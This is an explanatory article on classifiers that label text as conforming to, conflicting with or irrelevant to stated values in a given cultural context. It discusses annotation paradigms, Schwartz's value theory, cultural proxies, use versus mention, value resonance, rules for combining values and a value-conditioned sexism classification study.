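# Classifiers that check text against stated human values in cultural context

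## What is such a classifier asked to do?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or not spam. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, also treat sorting mail and grading homework as classification, since each assigns a category to an input. Classifiers that check text against human values have a harder task. They receive a text, a written statement of values and a description of a cultural setting, and they label the text as conforming to the values, conflicting with them or having no bearing on them.

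The task can be written as a function f(C, V, K) with three possible outputs: conforms, conflicts or not applicable. C is the text content, V is the stated value or values, and K is the cultural context. The first two inputs come from Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022). *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values* called the task value-aligned classification and tried it on sexism, with the labels sexist, non-sexist and not applicable. It defines a value as any quality, standard of behaviour or belief that people hold and can put into a phrase or a sentence. The user of the system supplies the value. Culture was not a separate input in that version, so a different culture meant a different V. Separating the two is useful because two communities can hold the same value in the same words and still disagree about which acts breach it.

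The third verdict, "not applicable", matters because most sentences have nothing to do with most values. Without it, a system would have to label "The meeting starts at ten" as either conforming or not conforming to a rule about giving offence.

### Filters with an implicit standard

An ordinary toxicity or sexism filter takes only the first input, C. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, which *Text Classification* (Minneker, 2026) describes as learning a function from texts to labels from labelled training data. People label a large number of texts by hand. The program turns each text into numbers, computes a score for each category and compares the result with the human label. Where the two differ, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal weights slightly to move the score towards the label. After many rounds, the program can score texts that nobody has labelled.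 Nobody has to write down what makes a text sexist, because the weights come to reflect whatever standard the labellers applied. As Bang and colleagues point out, that standard then stays fixed for every text the filter classifies.

The best-known example is Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it and found a gap between its public definition and its labels. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. The instructions to labellers require only one of these two conditions, so a rude remark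 that drives no one away counts as toxic even though it doesn't meet the published definition. A developer's published definition may therefore not be the standard that the filter learned. Perspective also scores text without its sender, target or conversation, so the same words get the same score everywhere.

That score is a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the score at which a text gets the label. Lowering the threshold catches more of the texts that deserve the label, but also more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often set the threshold separately for each study and did not report their choice. Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that applies the wrong standard. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human labels for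 political incivility. Even at the best threshold, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.33.

### One sentence, two values, two workplaces

In an invented example, a classifier checks the sentence "She told her colleague in front of the team that his plan was full of errors." The plan did contain errors. The stated value is either "avoid giving offence" or "honest criticism helps people improve". The setting is either a workplace where direct criticism is routine or one where criticism in front of others is an insult.

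| Stated value | Direct criticism is routine | Public criticism is an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid giving offence | Conforms | Conflicts |
| Honest criticism helps people improve | Conforms | Conforms |

In the top row, the verdict changes with the workplace, because what counts as offence depends on what people in that office take offence at. In the right-hand column, the workplace is the same and the verdict changes with the value. The verdict stays the same in the other two comparisons. Both values give the same result in the blunt office, and the value that favours honest criticism gives the same result in either office because it includes no condition about who else is in the room. Changing the text can also change the verdict. If she had spoken to him privately, there might be no conflict in the second workplace. If she had only sent him the plan, "not applicable" would be the natural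 answer in all four cells.

Two of these verdicts are debatable. A humiliated colleague may learn nothing from the criticism, in which case it fails to do what the second value favours it for. And if a remark offends nobody, "avoid giving offence" arguably doesn't apply to it. The wording of the values doesn't settle either point. These questions don't arise for a toxicity filter, which would give the sentence the same score in all four cases.

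The table also shows how a classifier can reach a decent score without doing the task. A program that answers "conforms" every time gets three cells out of four. Researchers often report macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy to expose this sort of thing. For each category it combines precision (P), the share of texts given a label that deserve it, with recall (R), the share of texts deserving the label that received it:

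F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "conforms" has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1 for that label, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 for "conflicts" is 0, so its macro-F1 over the two labels is 0.43, well below its accuracy of 75%.

But a program that uses the workplace and ignores the value also gets three cells right, with a macro-F1 of 0.73. It answers "conforms" for the blunt office and "conflicts" for the other. A program that uses the value and ignores the workplace can get the same score. Macro-F1 has no penalty for ignoring an input, although it does penalise neglecting a category. To detect an ignored input, a test needs cases in which the text stays the same while the value or the setting changes.

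### Applying a standard or predicting a verdict

The question "Does this remark conflict with the value?" can mean either applying a stated standard, regardless of who holds it, or predicting what members of a community would say about the remark. Applying "avoid giving offence" in the second workplace requires one fact about the people there, that public criticism insults them, whether or not they care about the value. Predicting their verdict requires knowing whether they care about it and what else they would weigh, since they might agree that the remark was insulting and still think that he deserved it.

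Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, make a matching distinction between two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out. If they disagree, either someone made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive labelling, annotators report their own beliefs, and disagreement is part of the result. Like an opinion survey, descriptive labelling requires a defined population and, for each text, dozens or even hundreds of people drawn from it. Few datasets come close to this, and one that recruited 641 annotators covered only 15 texts.

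To show the contrast, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. They measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement was 0.20. The other two groups judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement was 0.15 in the group given only a short definition and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines.

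The third result is awkward for value classifiers because a stated value is usually a phrase or a sentence, much closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines. If people given a short definition fall back on their own views, then a value such as "avoid giving offence" probably also leaves much of the verdict to an implicit standard, whether the judge is a person or a model trained on people's labels. This was one experiment on one topic, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

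Developers also cannot avoid the problem by asking people only whether certain features are present and letting the computer apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with invented codes for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. For each item, 20 people said whether the listed features were present, without seeing the rule, and another 20 saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. People were less likely to find a breach than to find the features that made the item a breach under the rule's wording. In all four settings, models trained on the feature labels reported more violations than human judges did. The effect was weakest for the comments, where 3.5% of items drew significantly different answers, compared with 37.8% of the meals. The shift may therefore be modest for text,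 but when someone collects reference labels, asking "Did she criticise him publicly?" is still no substitute for asking "Did she break the rule against giving offence?"

Research in this area often confuses describing people's values with judging what is right. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define their moral terms. They separate descriptive ethics, which records the values people hold, from normative ethics, which asks what is right and why. Several of the surveyed papers claimed to do descriptive ethics but then used their models to judge new situations. A model trained on survey-like labels can at best predict what the respondents would have said. Concluding from its output that an act is wrong requires a further argument, which the data do not contain.

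### Values, norms and policies

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Norms are more specific and concern what people expect of one another in a given kind of situation. For classifiers, a policy is a written set of rules for labelling text. It can be very long. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower passed on in 2021. In the office example, "avoid giving offence" is a value, and "raise a colleague's mistakes in private" is a norm. A policy might include an instruction to flag any message that criticises a named colleague's work and has more than two recipients. The norm is what differs between the two workplaces, and the classifier receives it through K.

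Schwartz's theory is a common source of lists of values for such systems. It derives ten basic values from three needs that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range of values into nineteen.

| Original value | Goal | Values in the refined theory |
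|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status and control | Dominance; resources; face |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking expectations | Rules; interpersonal |
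| Tradition | Keeping customs and religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The values lie on a circle. Neighbours share a motive, and values on opposite sides tend to pull against each other. Self-direction and stimulation face security, conformity and tradition across one axis; power and achievement face universalism and benevolence across the other. The finer list fits the office example rather well. "Avoid giving offence" is close to interpersonal conformity, and what the colleague loses in front of the team is face, which sits on the border between power and security. "Honest criticism helps people improve" has no obvious slot. It could express care for the colleague or a wish for successful work, and a value in a user's own words need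 not match any single entry. (Schwartz's "conformity" is one value among others and has nothing to do with the verdict "conforms". A text can conflict with conformity.)

Schwartz reports support for the circular structure from samples in 67 nations. The test of the nineteen values was smaller, with 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them university students. Schwartz and colleagues regard the circle as a continuum, like the colours, which researchers may divide into larger or smaller pieces. That suits a questionnaire but is less convenient for a classifier, which has to decide whether a sentence falls within a category. The evidence for the theory also concerns how people rate goals and describe themselves, and does not show that readers can agree on which value a sentence expresses.

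### Culture and its proxies

Culture is harder to define than value. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, use a working definition that includes a society's shared ideas, language and social practices. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers used proxies instead, observable things that stand in for culture. Some proxies are demographic, such as region, language or religion, and others are topics on which groups differ, such as food or etiquette. Region was the proxy in 37 of the papers, language in 35, and both together in 17.

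Language and country are popular indicators of cultural context because they are easy to obtain. A text always comes in some language, while a description of the setting is often missing. But people who share a language may live in very different settings. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. People in the same country can also differ in culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises test sets that treat a nation as culturally homogeneous, including one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

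The two workplaces in the example could be on the same street and use the same language. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that everyone belongs to several cultures at once, and professional cultures are among them. A country name in K would give the classifier little information about either office. The sentence "People here correct each other openly in meetings" would give it the information it needs, but somebody has to know this and write it down.

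The purpose of K also varies between projects. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, lists the ability to predict a population's answers to value surveys separately from the ability to behave in line with a culture's values. Success at predicting survey answers gives evidence about whether a system can predict a community's verdict, but little evidence about whether it can apply a given value to a sentence.

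### Prompting and fine-tuning

There are two usual ways to give a model V and K. One is prompting, where the user puts the value, the setting and the text into the input of a large language model, perhaps with a few solved examples, and asks for one of the three verdicts. The user can change the standard by editing the prompt, without changing the model's weights, and can replace the single value with a whole policy. However, the prompt's wording, and even the order of the examples, can affect the answer in unintended ways.

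In fine-tuning, a developer takes a smaller model that has already learned general patterns of language and trains it further on labelled pairs of a value and a text, which changes the model's parameters (its adjustable weights). Bang and colleagues used both methods, prompting a model with 175 billion parameters and fine-tuning others with 12 to 125 million. A small model is cheaper to run on millions of texts, but it depends heavily on its training cases. If "avoid giving offence" nearly always came with the label "conflicts", the model can learn to give that label whenever the phrase appears, and it will still score well on any test with the same imbalance.

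## When does a sentence conform to a value?

In the office example, the verdicts were about the act the sentence describes, in which a woman tells a colleague in front of the team that his plan is full of errors. The sentence reporting that act need not offend anybody. A manager who wants to know how the team behaves and a moderator deciding whether a post containing the sentence stays online could both ask a classifier whether the text conforms to "avoid giving offence". They would need different answers, because the manager is asking about the act and the moderator about the post.

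### Four relations

"Conforms" can name at least four relations between a text and a value. The examples here use the value "treat colleagues with respect".

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| The text mentions the value | "Respect is the third item on the agenda." |
| The text endorses or rejects the value | "Everybody on this team deserves respect." |
| The text describes an act that honours or breaches it | "He shouted at the intern." |
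| The text is itself such an act | "Shut up, you idiot," sent to a colleague |

A text can have several of these relations to a value at once, and they can conflict. "Learn some respect, you idiot" endorses respect and breaches it. Mentioning a value is neither for nor against it, so a mention may help to rule out "not applicable" but cannot decide between the other two verdicts. A text can also breach a value without naming it, as "He shouted at the intern" does with respect.

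What a text says about a person's involvement in a topic can matter as much as the topic itself. In *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026) wrote 12 sentences for each of 212 controversial topics, such as guns or eating meat. Within a topic, the sentences differed only in what they said about one person's involvement. Raters imagined overhearing each sentence about a friend who shared their values. They found 42% of the sentences offensive in which the friend prevented others from taking part in something, but only 6% of those in which the friend didn't take part. A classifier that recognised only the topic would miss this difference.

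The relations differ for reported speech, irony, quotation and a victim's account of a wrong. The table lists a plausible verdict for each, again using the value "treat colleagues with respect".

| Text | Writer's attitude | Act described | Text as an act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our director says interns don't deserve respect." | Not applicable | Conflicts | Not applicable |
| "He shouted at the intern again. What a respectful office." | Conforms | Conflicts | Debatable |
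| "'Shut up, you idiot' is no way to answer a colleague." | Conforms | Conflicts | Conforms |
| "He called me an idiot in front of everyone." | Probably conforms | Conflicts | Not applicable |

The "act described" column has the same verdict in every row, although nothing suggests that any of the four writers rejects the value. A filter based on the described act, or on the harsh words alone, would flag all four texts. That would suit a manager looking for mistreatment, but on a platform it would remove a rebuke and a victim's testimony along with the abuse.

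*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) instructs a model to read "John highlights that X" as a statement about John, which does not imply that X is true. This rule helps with reported speech, such as the director's opinion of interns, which it would attribute to the director. Irony has no marker like "highlights that", and people writing informally often leave out quotation marks.

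Philosophers call this the use–mention distinction: a person can use words to say something or mention them to talk about them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether three models could make this distinction in replies that challenge hateful or false posts, which tend to repeat what they object to. GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It also made more moderation errors on the replies where it had confused use and mention, wrongly flagging 16% of them, compared with 5% of the others. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

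Those models are old, but newer ones have a related weakness. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to judge the same texts separately by three criteria: offensive wording, the author's harmful intention, and practical help in doing harm. The models often flagged mild, joking and quoted words, though the wording criterion exempted them. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts that broke the wording criterion but only 33% of those that broke the intention criterion. Its accuracy on intention was still 91%, because few comments broke that criterion. The reference labels came from fixed formulas applied to another model's ratings, with human checks on a sample, so part of the gap may be disagreement between models. Even so, a good overall score doesn't show that a model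 has judged intention as instructed.

A text may describe the acts of several people. In a news story about an attack and a rescue, one party breaches the value of safety and another honours it, and a single verdict on the story loses this distinction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts*, therefore ask for a verdict on each actor. The best prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 47 out of 100 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels before calculating F1. Most of its errors were values that it missed or wrongly added, and it reversed the direction of a correctly identified value in only about 2% of cases. Models settled 91% of the reference labels without human verification, so the score partly measures whether one model agrees with others.

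Instructions to human or model raters don't always distinguish the relations. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) asks for one rating of whether a comment "promotes, describes, or defends" a value. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test, counting a value as present in advice only if removing the value would change the recommendation. A value can pass this test even if the text is neutral towards it. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collects two scores, one for how closely the author resembles someone guided by the value and one for the text's attitude towards it. Results from the three methods are not comparable, even when the list of values is the same.

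### Resonance

*Recognizing Value Resonance with Resonance-Tuned RoBERTa* (Benkler, Friedman and colleagues, 2024) defines a relation called resonance, which cuts across these four, between a text P and a value H, both written as sentences. P resonates with H if a person who believes P would most likely hold H as a value. P conflicts with H if that person would most likely hold an opposing belief. P is neutral if, other things being equal, the person would probably have no position on H.

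They contrast resonance with two older tasks in language technology. Textual entailment involves deciding whether one text implies another, and stance detection involves deciding whether a text favours or opposes a target, usually a topic such as atheism. In their example, a train passenger says over the phone that they are quitting their job because they work too much to see their family. The remark entails that somebody is quitting a job, and its stance towards "family" is favourable. It also resonates with "Work should not come before family", although the passenger never says this. The value does not follow logically from the remark either, since someone could leave one exhausting job and still think that work usually comes first.

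Value conformity is fairly easy to distinguish from entailment but harder to distinguish from stance detection, because the target of a stance can be a full sentence as well as a topic. In a follow-up paper, *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) trained one model on value pairs and stance pairs together, using the same three labels for both.

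The definition also requires annotators to predict what someone who believes the sentence "would most likely" value. That depends on which believers they consider, and the definition doesn't specify a population. Annotators will probably imagine people like themselves, so their own cultural context will affect the labels without being recorded. Factual reports are also hard to label, because believing one doesn't commit a person to any value. The man who called his colleague an idiot can believe the colleague's sentence "He called me an idiot in front of everyone." To label that sentence as resonating with respect, an annotator has to read it as a complaint. Resonance also doesn't cover what a text does to the person it addresses. "Learn some respect, you idiot" resonates with respect even though it is an insult.

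Benkler and colleagues tested the idea on the World Values Corpus, a hand-labelled set of 2,074 pairs of English sentences. Its 384 value statements restate or contradict answer options from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The researchers wrote each of the 679 texts with a particular value in mind. About a quarter of the material expresses a view of the value directly, and the rest conveys it through a short narrative. The experiments used 1,664 of the narrative pairs and kept 333 of them for the final test.

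The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model already trained on entailment, on the corpus. They compared it with five entailment models and with GPT-3.5 using nine prompts. For the competitors, the table gives the best result on each measure, so the results may come from different models or prompts. The last row is a calculation from the test set, in which 217 of the 333 pairs are neutral.

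| System | Accuracy | F1 for "conflicts" |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa tuned on the corpus | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Best GPT-3.5 prompt | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Best entailment model | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Always answering "neutral" | 0.65 | 0 |

These scores are dated, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. They support the claim that resonance differs from entailment, because the best entailment model was slightly less accurate than a program that ignores the text. They are much weaker evidence that the tuned model could recognise values. The researchers wrote each text to fit a value, so the texts express values more neatly than most people's writing does. There are also three times as many pairs as texts, so most pairs must join a text to a value other than the one its writer had in mind. Many of the neutral pairs probably arose this way, in which case a system could identify them by checking whether the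 two sentences share a topic. Sentences also recur across pairs, so unless the researchers kept the training and test sentences separate, the tuned model was trained on many of the test sentences.

Benkler and colleagues warn against reading their results as performance on real cultural texts. On arguments from another collection, the best GPT-3.5 prompt was more accurate than the model tuned only on the World Values Corpus. Friedman and colleagues' later model scored 0.97 on the corpus but 0.78 and 0.71 on two sets of real tweets. The tweets came from a stance detection contest, so the drop reflects a change of task as well as text. Both scores beat the contest's winners, but a near-perfect score on the corpus doesn't carry over to sentences that weren't written for the task.

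### What a value word leaves open

Even when everybody agrees on what it means for a sentence to conform to a value, the value's wording may not determine whether a particular sentence does. People can share a value but think of different behaviour when they hear its name. Psychologists call such a concrete example of behaviour an instantiation of the value.

In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018), Hanel, Maio and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered. For "protecting the environment", 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For "creativity", 57% of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6% of the Indians. No other difference across the 23 values exceeded 50 percentage points. Answers varied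 so much within each country that the researchers found few clear differences between countries. Most participants were students, only about 35 people per country answered for each value, and the Indian responses, written in English, were hard to interpret.

In a second study, whose task was closer to a classifier's, 677 people in Brazil and the United Kingdom were given a behaviour and chose which of six values it promoted most. For 86 of 137 behaviours, both groups clearly chose the value that the researchers expected, even though many of these behaviours were ones their compatriots had rarely mentioned. For example, British participants seldom think of saving water as an example of protecting the environment, but they recognise it as one. The two groups disagreed widely on five behaviours. In the most striking case, 84% of the Brazilians matched "living your own life and not following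 the crowd" with self-discipline, while 83% of the British matched it with freedom. These two values conflict in Schwartz's theory.

What comes to people's minds affects which examples they write for a training set. A model trained on British examples of creativity might therefore only weakly associate the value with a clever repair to a water pump, even though British readers would recognise the connection if shown it. The second study suggests that people's verdicts differ less between countries than their examples do. However, it only covers which value people choose, not whether they agree that an act conforms to or conflicts with that value.

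People who share a broad value can also disagree about what it covers. Hanel and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people in Turkey value equality as much as people in other European countries do but endorse gender equality less. In Turkey, support for the abstract value was even slightly negatively associated with support for gender equality. A classifier given only the word "equality" has to decide whether a sentence about women's wages falls under it, without information about what the person who supplied the value meant.

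More examples can fix some of these problems but not others. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) argued that disputes about the proper use of certain concepts are endless yet reasonable. Such a concept expresses approval of an achievement with several parts, and people can rank the parts differently without contradicting themselves. What counts as the achievement also changes with circumstances, in ways nobody can specify in advance. Each side knows that others use the concept differently and defends its own use against theirs.

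Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles. The title goes to the team that plays best, but there are no points and no official judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it the true champion. All of them care about the same game, and no general method can decide between them. Gallie thinks democracy works like this. Some people put the power to vote governments out first, others equal access to political office, and others continuous participation by citizens. Social justice has two main versions, one based on merit and the other on cooperation and giving everyone who cooperates the means for a decent life.

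"The whole bonus should go to whoever sold the most" conforms to the merit version of social justice and arguably conflicts with the other version. The developer could add a definition to the stated value, but that would mean choosing between the two versions, whereas a list of examples for "protecting the environment" only clarifies a vague instruction. Annotators who disagree about the bonus may all have understood the term correctly.

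Gallie considers the objection that the disputants may be using one word for two different concepts, and that the argument would end if they used two words. He replies that the rival uses may descend from a common model whose authority every side accepts, as many political movements look back to the French Revolution. Each side claims to be carrying on that model, so giving them separate words would not settle which of them is right. For a classifier, separate values such as "reward merit" and "provide for everyone who contributes" are still the better choice, since they at least make clear which version of social justice the text was checked against. But the developer couldn't then present either verdict as the answer to whether the text is socially just.

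Not every value has this problem. Gallie sets apart the central concepts of ethics, whose everyday use appears to have a single, generally accepted description. His account is a philosophical analysis without measurements, so it can't show how often ordinary stated values are contested in his sense.

### When values pull apart

A user may supply several values at once, and a text can satisfy one by breaching another. *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reporting a crime one has witnessed. The norm that people should be brave supports reporting it, and the norm that people may protect themselves from danger counts against it. The paper's system, ClarityEthic, writes a norm and a reason for each side and predicts whether people would support the act. In its standard setting, the prediction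 uses only the description of the act, so the norms can't show why the system favored one side.

When a sentence is checked against two stated values, somebody has to choose a rule for combining the verdicts. In the workplace where public criticism is an insult, the colleague's remark conflicts with "avoid giving offence" and conforms to "honest criticism helps people improve". Three rules are common candidates.

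Under the strictest rule, the text must meet every value that applies to it. One breach is enough for "conflicts".

A weighted sum lets a gain on one value make up for a loss on another. Each value gets a score s between −1 for a clear conflict and +1 for clear conformity, and a weight w for its importance:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂

The text conforms if S is above zero and conflicts if S is below zero. With a weight of 0.6 for avoiding offence and 0.4 for honest criticism, the remark scores −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 and conflicts. If the criticism causes only mild embarrassment, the offence score might be −0.3, so the sum is −0.18 + 0.4 = 0.22 and the remark conforms.

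A ranked priority puts the values in order, and the highest-ranked value that applies to the sentence determines the verdict.

| Rule | Direct criticism is routine | It causes mild embarrassment | It is a serious insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value must be met | Conforms | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Weighted sum (offence 0.6, criticism 0.4) | Conforms | Conforms | Conflicts |
| Ranked, offence first | Conforms | Conflicts | Conflicts |
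| Ranked, criticism first | Conforms | Conforms | Conforms |

The text and the values are the same in every row, so differences within a column come only from the rule. Each rule also has a weakness. If every value must be met, adding values can create conflicts but never remove one, and a long list may leave very little text that conforms. Under a ranking, a trivial breach of the top value can outweigh everything below it. If avoiding offence comes first, slight embarrassment makes the remark a breach, even when the errors in the plan would have made a bridge collapse.

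The weighted sum avoids both problems but needs weights that are hard to justify, because the two values don't specify how much offence a given improvement is worth. The sum can also hide a conflict between values. With equal weights, the serious insult scores zero, the same as a sentence about the weather. A system that uses sums therefore has to check separately whether any value applies.

Wiegand and colleagues collected judgements on 2,532 sentences from Christians, conservatives, liberals and ecologically conscious people in the United States. Of these sentences, 1,339 offended at least one group and 152 offended all four. A filter that flags whatever offends any group would therefore flag 53%, while one that flags only what offends all four would flag 6%. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary text, because the researchers picked topics on which they expected disagreement. The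 groups also don't each represent a single value.

The "all conditions" pattern can also make a filter more lenient, if a text must meet every condition to count as a breach. For example, Zhang and colleagues' formula for harmful intention uses ratings from 0 to 10 and labels a text unsafe only if its harmful theme scores above 3, its approval of the harmful act scores above 3, and the approval score exceeds the score for the author's neutrality by more than 2. A news report that quotes a threat may score 8 for theme but only 1 for approval, so the formula would not label it unsafe. An instruction that "all conditions must be met" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the conditions are for conforming to the value or for conflicting with it.

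A classifier can report a separate verdict for each value instead of combining them. This shows the user where the verdicts differ, but someone who has to keep or delete a post still needs a single decision. If the user supplies several values but no rule for combining them, a language model asked for one verdict will still produce one. The relative importance of the values then remains an implicit standard.

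### The text and its author

Benkler and colleagues define resonance through an imagined person who believes the text. Friedman and colleagues advise against treating the actual author as that person. They regard the values their system finds as plausible implications of a text, which its author may not have intended. They also say that nobody should use the system to judge people morally or to sort them by their commitments, because they have not validated it for that. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* does build the author into one of its scores.

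One of their own demonstrations shows why. They asked GPT-4 to write online comments for and against standardised admission tests, and their system found opposing values in the two sets. Those values came from the assignment, as they would for a student told to argue one side in a debate. Novelists write lines for villains, and people quote opinions they reject. People also sometimes act against values they hold. The woman who criticised her colleague may care a great deal about his feelings and have lost her temper once. To conclude that she doesn't care, we would need to know how she behaves over time, which a single sentence can't show.

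A classifier may still need facts about the author as input. Members of some groups use slurs for their own group to show pride or friendship, and the same words from an outsider would be abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned supplied the reference labels and were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. None of the systems reliably matched these labels. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Some of the moderation tools report only whether a text is harmful, and Chance and Chang had to count "harmful" as "derogatory", which may explain part of the disagreement.

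The labels in that test are conditional on the author being a member of the group. A platform often doesn't know whether the author is one. If it guesses from the post or the profile, it is classifying the person after all, and a wrong guess can lead it to label a friendly remark a breach.

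## How is a model trained to judge by values it is given?

Bang and colleagues could not find a dataset for training a classifier that takes the value as an input, so they made one. They had a large language model write the training texts and then fine-tuned much smaller models on them. The training objective is

L(θ) = log P(Y | V, C; θ)

As before, C is the text and V is the stated value. Y is the correct label, θ is the model's weights, and P is the probability the model assigns to the correct label given both inputs. Training adjusts the weights to make the logarithm of P as high as possible over all the examples. The logarithm is −0.69 when P is 0.5 and −0.11 when P is 0.9, which is close to the maximum of zero.

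An ordinary sexism filter is trained on the same objective without the value V. Neither objective accounts for how the model arrives at the label, so a model that uses a shortcut can score as well as one that compares the text with the value. The training examples therefore have to rule out shortcuts.

### Nineteen pairs of opposing values

The test texts come from an earlier project. Parikh, Abburi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework*, collected 13,023 accounts from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website where people describe sexism that they have suffered or witnessed. Ten annotators, most of whom had studied gender or sexuality, sorted the accounts into 23 categories, and an account could belong to several. Bang and colleagues used 19 of the categories. For each they wrote a value under which the accounts count as sexist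 and a counter-value under which they don't. Four of the pairs, slightly shortened, are:

| Category | Value | Counter-value |
|---|---|---|
| Role stereotyping | Men and women are equally capable in any role | Men and women differ biologically, so some roles suit women better |
| Pay gap | Men and women should earn the same for the same work | Women earn less because they contribute less |
| Denial of sexist misconduct | No sexist comment or behaviour is acceptable | Some comments or behaviours can count as banter |
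| Victim blaming | Victims are never responsible for what was done to them | Victims are responsible in some cases |

To produce training texts, the researchers gave the large model OPT-175B a value or counter-value, a label and five hand-labelled examples in random order, and the model continued the list. They removed duplicates, copies of the examples and texts of fewer than three words, and kept up to 200 texts per category, half generated from the value and half from the counter-value. They added every text to the training set twice, once with the value and the label "sexist", and once with the counter-value and the label "non-sexist". For the label "not applicable", they paired texts with a statement from another category, such as a text about stereotyped roles with the value on equal pay. This produced 10,722 examples for fine-tuning three small models, ALBERT, RoBERTa and BART.

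The test set follows the same pattern but uses the real accounts. It has 17,720 triples of text, value and label, with a third for each label. Here "sexist" corresponds to "conflicts", and "non-sexist" to "conforms".

The table shows the main scores out of 100. Weighted F1 averages the labels' F1 scores in proportion to how common each label is, so with three equally common labels it equals macro-F1. For the last column, the researchers kept the values of three randomly chosen categories out of training and tested the models only on those values. The bottom row shows the calculated scores for a simple rule that does not use the text.

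| System | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Weighted F1, unseen values |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, prompted directly | 55.2 | 54.8 | 30.2 |
| RoBERTa, hand-labelled examples only | 64.5 | 55.2 | 45.4 |
| RoBERTa, with generated texts | 73.2 | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| BART, with generated texts | 74.1 | 74.4 | 55.9 |
| Rule that reads only the value | 66.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

The small models did much better than OPT-175B, the large model that had written their training texts. Bang and colleagues suggest that writing a text to order is closer to what a language model normally does than choosing one of three labels. On unseen values, OPT-175B's accuracy was 33%, the level of guessing. It had not been trained on the task for either test, so its better score in the main test probably came from solved examples in the prompt that covered the same categories. OPT-175B dates from 2022, so its low accuracy is weak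 evidence about current models.

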